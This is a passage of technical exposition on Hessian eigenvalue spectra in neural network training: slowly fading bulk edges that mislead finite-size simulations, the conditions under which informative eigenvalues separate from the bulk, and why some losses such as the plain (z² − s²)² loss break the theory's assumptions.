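The jump also makes simulations misleading. With this type of transition, the density of eigenvalues fades out extremely slowly towards the lower edge of the bulk, so a matrix of ordinary size has none in the outermost part. Its lowest bulk eigenvalue typically lies about 1/log N above the theoretical edge, compared with N^(−2/3) for a sharp edge. For N = 1000, ignoring constants, these distances are 0.14 and 0.01. An informative eigenvalue can therefore separate from the bulk at a smaller α than large-N theory predicts. Annesi and colleagues estimated the lowest α at which this can happen and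 found that it decreased with every increase in width, even where the theoretical threshold rose.

A wide network with a more informative start may still get trapped in minima later. For a single neuron, training can destroy the early curvature, and Annesi and colleagues leave open how extra neurons affect the Hessian where training stalls. Their result is most directly useful for choosing a starting point from the Hessian, or when N is small enough for gradient descent to use the early curvature before it disappears.

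### Where the thresholds apply

All the thresholds for losses built from data assume Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates. For other inputs, one can still compute the Hessian where training stalls, but the thresholds may differ, and the data can have prominent directions unrelated to the signal. Even with Gaussian inputs, Montanari and Wang's analysis allows for separate eigenvalues whose eigenvectors do not point towards the signal. A negative eigenvalue separate from the bulk is therefore not enough evidence that gradient descent can escape towards the signal.

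The second derivative of the loss must also stay above some fixed value. The normalised phase retrieval loss and the Huber loss with these activations meet this condition. The plain loss (z² − s²)² does not, because its second derivative, 12z² − 4s², can be arbitrarily negative on a sample with a large s. A few such samples are enough to produce very negative eigenvalues, so the bulk has no fixed lower edge from which an informative eigenvalue could separate.
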